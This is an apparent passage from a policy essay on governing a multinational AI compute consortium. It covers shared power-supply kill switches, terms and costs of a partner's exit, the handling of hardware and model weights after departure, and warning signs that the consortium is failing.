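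Partners cannot buy chips with shared kill switches today. Nvidia opposes kill switches in its products, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill expressly does not require them. A consortium could instead put a shared switch in the power supply. A sensible rule would let any two founders order a pause of up to 72 hours and require a vote for anything longer. Nobody should be able to destroy hardware remotely. The switch would not help if the host had already copied the model to another site.

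### Terms for leaving

#### Notice and money

MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the state must remove its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them unusable. Few governments would join a commercial or scientific consortium on those terms.

A long notice period protects the budget but gives the departing partner more time to learn the consortium's training methods. The agreement can require contributions for another 12 months but end access to new methods on the day of notice. The partner should also pay its share of orders the consortium has already placed. If it has a 10% share and €600 million of a chip order is still unpaid, it owes €60 million. It should not receive a refund for past research, but the others should repay any advance for computing time it will not use, to avoid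 a long dispute like Eurodif's with Iran.

A consortium needs a separate budget for expelling a partner, since the Pentagon had to pay to move production out of Turkey when it removed the country from the F-35 program. A partner that leaves on good terms may want to return, as Britain did at Airbus, so the agreement should state how much a former partner must pay to rejoin.

#### Hardware on the departing partner's territory

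The other partners may own processors in a building they can no longer enter. They can remove the processors, rent them to the former partner or sell them to it. Selling is usually simplest, because moving them abroad may require an American licence.

The agreement should fix the price as of the day of notice. If 40,000 processors are worth €1 billion and lose 40% of their value each year, each month of delay would at first lower the price by about €40 million. A buyer that paid the value on the day of sale would therefore profit from a slow negotiation.

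#### Weights and duties that continue

Nobody can prove that a former partner has deleted every copy of a model, so giving it the right to keep using the versions it already holds is more realistic than requiring it to destroy them. The former partner should receive no later versions, and the limit on building new models from the joint one should continue for two years after it leaves. If the partners split the key to an encrypted copy, they have to decide whether a former partner can still ask the others for their parts of the key when its service fails.

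Several other duties should outlast membership:

- The former partner keeps unpublished methods secret until others publish them, or for at most three years.
- It does not pass the weights to other states or companies without consent, and it reports suspected leaks within days.
- It lets the panel inspect its records for one year, so that it cannot escape an investigation by leaving.
- It accepts arbitration for anything that happened while it was a member.

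### Early signs of a failing consortium

Partners rarely announce that they have lost interest. They are more likely to keep attending meetings while they move their best resources elsewhere. A few simple records can reveal this:

- **Late contributions.** The laboratory compares the GPU-hours promised and delivered each month, and notes the age of the processors.
- **The best staff kept at home.** Partners send junior researchers, call senior ones back early, or pay more for the same job in the national laboratory.
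- **Growing exemptions.** The list of protected national projects becomes longer, or partners describe more of their training as military.
- **Frequent emergencies.** A host reclaims shared processors every few months, usually when its own programme is short of them.
- **Weak demand for the joint model.** Ministries in the member states choose a national or American model although the joint one is free to them.

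Any one of these can have an innocent cause, such as a delayed budget or a late chip delivery. If two of them persist for six months, the partners should hold a formal review, with the power to shrink the programme or end it while there is still money to divide.
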